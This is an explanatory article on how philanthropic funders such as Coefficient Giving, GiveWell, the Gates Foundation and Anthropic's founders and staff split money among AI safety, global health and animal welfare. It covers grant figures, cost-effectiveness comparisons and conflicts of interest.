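Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, made its largest grant to date in August 2026, for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

A funder's choices depend on its values and its beliefs about the facts. They also depend on what its donors want, what the law allows, what its staff know how to assess and what other funders already cover. Funders explain why they made a grant more often than why they left out a cause, so outsiders have to infer many of the reasons.

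### Coefficient Giving and its three areas

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the funder took up AI about ten years ago because a low probability of a very large outcome justified the attention. Berger argues that if farmed animals matter morally, the way people treat them is a huge and neglected problem. He also thinks philanthropy should back causes that have strong ethical arguments but lack the support of a majority of voters or paying customers, and says this is part of the reason for funding global health.

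In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reports that its health grants have saved over 100,000 lives and its animal grants have improved the lives of over 3 billion farmed animals. Coefficient Giving projects that the animal reforms, if they last, will help another 10 billion animals over ten years. For AI safety, Berger describes a new field of researchers and organisations but gives no estimate of how much they have reduced the risk.

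Berger spent most of those years on global health and wellbeing, and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as colleagues thought. Each year Berger thought AI might keep improving quickly but half expected a slowdown, which didn't come. By March 2026 Berger thought that people who expected human-level AI soon had made better predictions, and that fast progress looked like the default, but cautioned that bubbles also form when people expect a trend to continue because it has so far.

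This was a change of mind about facts, mostly about how soon powerful AI will arrive. A donor also needs to know whether grants make AI safer. Berger's best evidence on that is the growth of some projects that received small early grants. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a side project of some Stanford students, which became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS started with five fellows and now takes around 100 at a time, and it reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger's wife works there, as Berger points out.) So money can build a field, but a donor still has to guess how much a larger field lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

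Coefficient Giving thinks important gaps remain in AI safety despite the new money. Its *Project Tailwind*, which calls for people to start ambitious projects in the field, is based on the premise that "the world is not ready for transformative AI" and that nobody is responsible for some of the critical problems.

### The dispute over GiveWell's billions

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving expected its $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations to make up a little over 10% of its 2026 giving. When it raised the amount to $1 billion in July, Dalva, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, called the increase a bad decision. They argued that under a wide range of beliefs, donations to AI, biosecurity, American democracy, reproductive technology or new farming technology would have a much higher expected return over ten years.

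Other users replied that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of the money, had confirmed larger budgets in every category for 2026. Dalva had assumed that GiveWell's money came out of the other areas' budgets, and was much less opposed after learning that it might not.

That answers only part of the objection. A dollar spent on bed nets this year can't pay for AI research later, however large the fortune is. The reply is stronger if a shortage of staff, rather than of money, limits AI grants.

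Coefficient Giving defends the increase mainly on grounds of timing. It expects far more money for global health in later years, so the best opportunities are cheaper to fund now. It also expects that if transformative AI goes well, the world could become much richer and need less global health giving. These are reasons to spend a health budget sooner, but they don't show how large that budget should be compared with the one for AI.

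Choosing GiveWell over Coefficient Giving's own health grants took a more detailed comparison. Researchers from the two organisations scored samples of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, which Coefficient Giving rated 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did. But Coefficient Giving rated its own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell did. Many of those grants pay for policy work or research, so their ratings depend on guesses about how likely they are to succeed and how long the effects will last.

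In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both sets of researchers and multiplied GiveWell's scores by 1.6 instead of 1.18. It also values health relative to income 25% more than GiveWell does. Since about 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants come through health, this raises their score by another 19%. The larger multiplier and a higher estimate of the health share together made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better than before.

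This revision may have determined where the next dollar went. On the new conversion, a grant at GiveWell's minimum of 6 times its cash yardstick scores about 1,330 on Coefficient Giving's scale, above the 1,000 minimum for Coefficient Giving's own health grants. Without the 44% increase, the same grant would score about 930, just below that minimum. Most of the increase came from a judgement about how far to trust estimates for risky projects, and only a little from how Coefficient Giving values health.

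In July, Coefficient Giving called the $1 billion a one-off surge. Four months later, Reid (2026) announced another $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, more than in 2015. Some of the new malaria money will go through a partnership with the Global Fund. The partnership concentrates on the countries with the most malaria and supports only programmes that meet GiveWell's minimum.

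Reid accepts that more funding lowers the marginal return but expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can pay for. By 30 November, Coefficient Giving had funded only about $373 million in grants from the $1 billion meant for 2026, though some of the rest may follow in December. It's too early to know how good GiveWell's grants will be at several times their former scale.

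Another forum user thought the grant was outstanding but worried that it made two of the largest funders in effective altruism depend on the same volatile AI wealth. This user advised that people giving thousands of dollars should carry on as before, and that people giving millions should help build organisations that could use next year's money. The user disclosed that they run a fund for such organisations.

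### GiveWell and the Gates Foundation

GiveWell raised $616 million in the year covered by its latest report and directed $427 million to programmes in 32 countries (GiveWell, 2026). It estimates that these programmes will save 86,000 lives. That is about $5,000 per life, almost exactly the benchmark, even though some of the money was for benefits other than saving lives.

One reason GiveWell gives for not relying on estimates of speculative work is that they are "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions". It can therefore leave out AI safety without believing that the risk is small. Its treatment of long shots and weak evidence best explains this choice, but its role also matters. GiveWell offers donors health and poverty programmes whose results it can estimate from evidence, and an AI fund would be a very different service.

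The Gates Foundation dominates global health philanthropy. Coefficient Giving gave about a tenth as much in 2025. Berger says the Gates Foundation declares in its mission statement that all lives have equal value, but doubts that it would claim to have a "governing philosophy". Valuing lives equally gives it a strong reason to work in poor countries, where saving a life costs far less than in rich ones.

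But the principle doesn't explain why the foundation treats AI mainly as a tool for better health care. An AI catastrophe would also kill people whose lives have equal value, so a funder could hold the same principle and give everything to AI safety. The foundation may think that the risk is low, that its money can do little about it, or that health is what it does best. Its focus on people also seems to depend on a narrower principle than the one in its mission statement, since "all lives" could include hens.

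### Funds that begin with a cause

The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb endowed the Navigation Fund with about $1 billion, and its grants grew from $4 million in its first year to over $60 million in 2025. It runs two of the animal funds that receive money from the Cross-Cause Fund, but it also supports AI safety, so its animal work doesn't show that it ranks animals above everything else. A funder using the donor's figures would prefer hens to bednets as long as it gave a hen a welfare range above 1% of a human's. It could also choose animals because so few other funders do.

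Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund is for people who have already decided to give to AI safety. Longview has to judge which AI projects are best, but it doesn't have to show donors that AI safety does more good than bed nets. Someone who gives to the fund probably thinks the risk from AI is substantial and that good grants can reduce it. They needn't care about the far future, because at a 10% risk, the estimated benefit to people alive today can be enough to justify giving.

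Donors' wishes also shape what Longview supports within AI. Its Emerging Challenges Fund, which appeals to a wide range of donors, looks for projects whose benefits are easy to explain. This tends to exclude politically sensitive work, even if Longview's staff think some of it is excellent.

The OpenAI Foundation's work partly overlaps with Coefficient Giving's. Berger told Smith that one of the foundation's big areas is AI resilience, which means helping society withstand harm from AI. The foundation also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease. This combination makes sense for a funder that expects AI to bring great benefits as well as dangers. It also suits a foundation that controls an AI company, knows the technology well and holds most of its wealth in the company's shares. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

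### What Anthropic's founders and staff intend

Some of Anthropic's founders were thinking about how to compare charities long before they were rich. In *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, a post on GiveWell's blog, Amodei (2010) used a recent donation to explain how to choose a charity. Pollard reports that another founder, Jared Kaplan, recalls that he and Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing which causes could do the most good.

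Amodei defended philanthropy in a January 2026 essay, calling it "cynical and nihilistic" to assume that giving must be fraudulent or useless, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. But Anthropic's founders haven't said which causes will receive their money. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the company's filing for its stock market listing leaves the timing, amounts and recipients undecided. The founders may also have to wait up to a year after the listing to sell all their shares.

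Employees may give sooner. About half of the staff take part in the company's donation programme, which matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion and the company will add $53 billion. If employees gave away a tenth of this $76 billion each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $760 million a year. Coefficient Giving expects to commit a little more than that to AI safety in 2026.

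The company's own fund could support other causes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to ordinary charities and direct payments to particular groups of people, and uses workers harmed by AI as its main example. Anthropic has also promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and a firefighters' toy programme, among others. So much of the new money may go to none of the three areas.

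There are hints that some Anthropic employees will give to familiar causes. Nearly 30 had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark have publicly promised to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. If employees rely on GiveWell or Coefficient Giving for advice, much of their money could pay for bednets. But people who go to such conferences or sign public pledges probably aren't typical of a company with 5,300 employees.

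### Whether AI money will favour the AI companies

Critics worry that donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic will favour its approach to safety. These donors may fund alignment research, tests of AI models and moderate regulation, but not groups that want to stop AI development. One forum user predicted that such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. Critics see this reasoning as convenient for Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the refusal serves Anthropic's interests.

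Self-interest isn't the only explanation, though. Anthropic's employees would probably prefer technical research even if they owned no shares, because people who thought building AI was indefensible were unlikely to join. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Still, honest agreement can make a field just as lopsided as self-interest can, and campaigns for a pause would lose out in both cases.

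The clearest conflict concerns organisations that check Anthropic's claims. Karnofsky has said that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for possible outside reviewers. METR, which reviewed two parts of the company's August risk report, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has turned down other gifts as well. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, while the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees. (Transformer has a conflict too, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder, as it discloses.)

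Coefficient Giving now routinely donates any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither it nor Good Ventures profits from the companies it funds. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 for a similar reason. These steps remove the most direct conflict of interest, but Coefficient Giving's plans still depend partly on future donors, many of whom will be rich only if AI companies do well.

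A donor with no such ties could correct for this by supporting projects that employees of AI companies like Anthropic are least likely to fund, such as campaigns for strict laws or a pause, if the donor thinks those projects are effective.

### AI or neglected animals

Some donors think bed nets don't belong in the comparison. In a forum discussion from before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, one experienced donor said the hard choice was between AI safety and "neglected animals", such as invertebrates and wild animals. This donor thought giving to GiveWell's charities was better than 99.99% of charitable giving, but found it hard to believe they were the best choice for someone who counts everyone's welfare equally and wants to do as much good as possible.

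The donor's rule of thumb depended on what other funders were doing. Open Philanthropy gave a lot to AI safety but nothing to these animals, so the next dollar for AI did much less good than the first ones had. The donor would therefore choose the animals unless AI was more than ten times as important, leaving existing funding aside. For example, if AI is eight times as important but existing funding has cut the return on its next dollar to a tenth, a dollar for the animals does 1.25 times as much good. The donor leaned slightly towards AI but thought well-informed people could reasonably disagree.

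The donor had also learned that judging AI organisations well takes a lot of private information, while public information is usually enough to judge animal charities. Someone without contacts in AI could therefore reasonably choose animal charities, even if they thought the best AI projects did more good.

Another donor in the discussion gave mostly to neglected animals out of risk aversion. This donor argued that nobody knew whether AI safety groups would do more good than harm, and that a future aligned with human values could still be terrible for animals. On this view, AI matters enormously, but a donor probably can't tell which projects will help.

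Others in these debates would add mental health, pandemics or American democracy to the list, which would make the comparison longer but not change the method.

### Same beliefs, different grants

More evidence could settle some of the disagreements between funders, but others are about values or reflect the funders' different positions. The reasons in the last column are partly inferred.

| Where funders differ | Main reason |
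|---|---|
| The Navigation Fund pays for better lives for hens, and the Gates Foundation concentrates on people | Values: how much animals count |
| Coefficient Giving gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does | Values: health against income |
| Coefficient Giving rates its own policy and research grants three times as highly as GiveWell does | Facts: how often such grants succeed and how long their effects last |
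| Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund avoids some politically sensitive work that other funders support | Role: what its donors will accept |
| Good Ventures doesn't fund political campaigns, and some individual donors do | Role: what the law allows |

A funder's role can greatly affect where its money goes. Transformer describes an AI safety researcher who gave $129,000, more than a year's income, mostly to American politicians who support AI safety laws. Good Ventures can't legally do the same. Suppose both believe that a dollar for a good campaign does three times as much good as a dollar for research. The researcher will fund campaigns and Good Ventures will fund research, although they agree about the risk, the value of the future and the best use of an unrestricted dollar.

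People can also support the same grant for different reasons. Berger and Otis Reid, who leads Coefficient Giving's health work, both supported the $1 billion, though they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Berger thinks that GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants usefully balance Coefficient Giving's riskier ones, while Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already accounts for that benefit.

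An employee's own donations may also be very different from their employer's grants. One GiveWell employee gives mostly to animal welfare and to preventing global catastrophes, and hasn't donated to GiveWell since starting work there.
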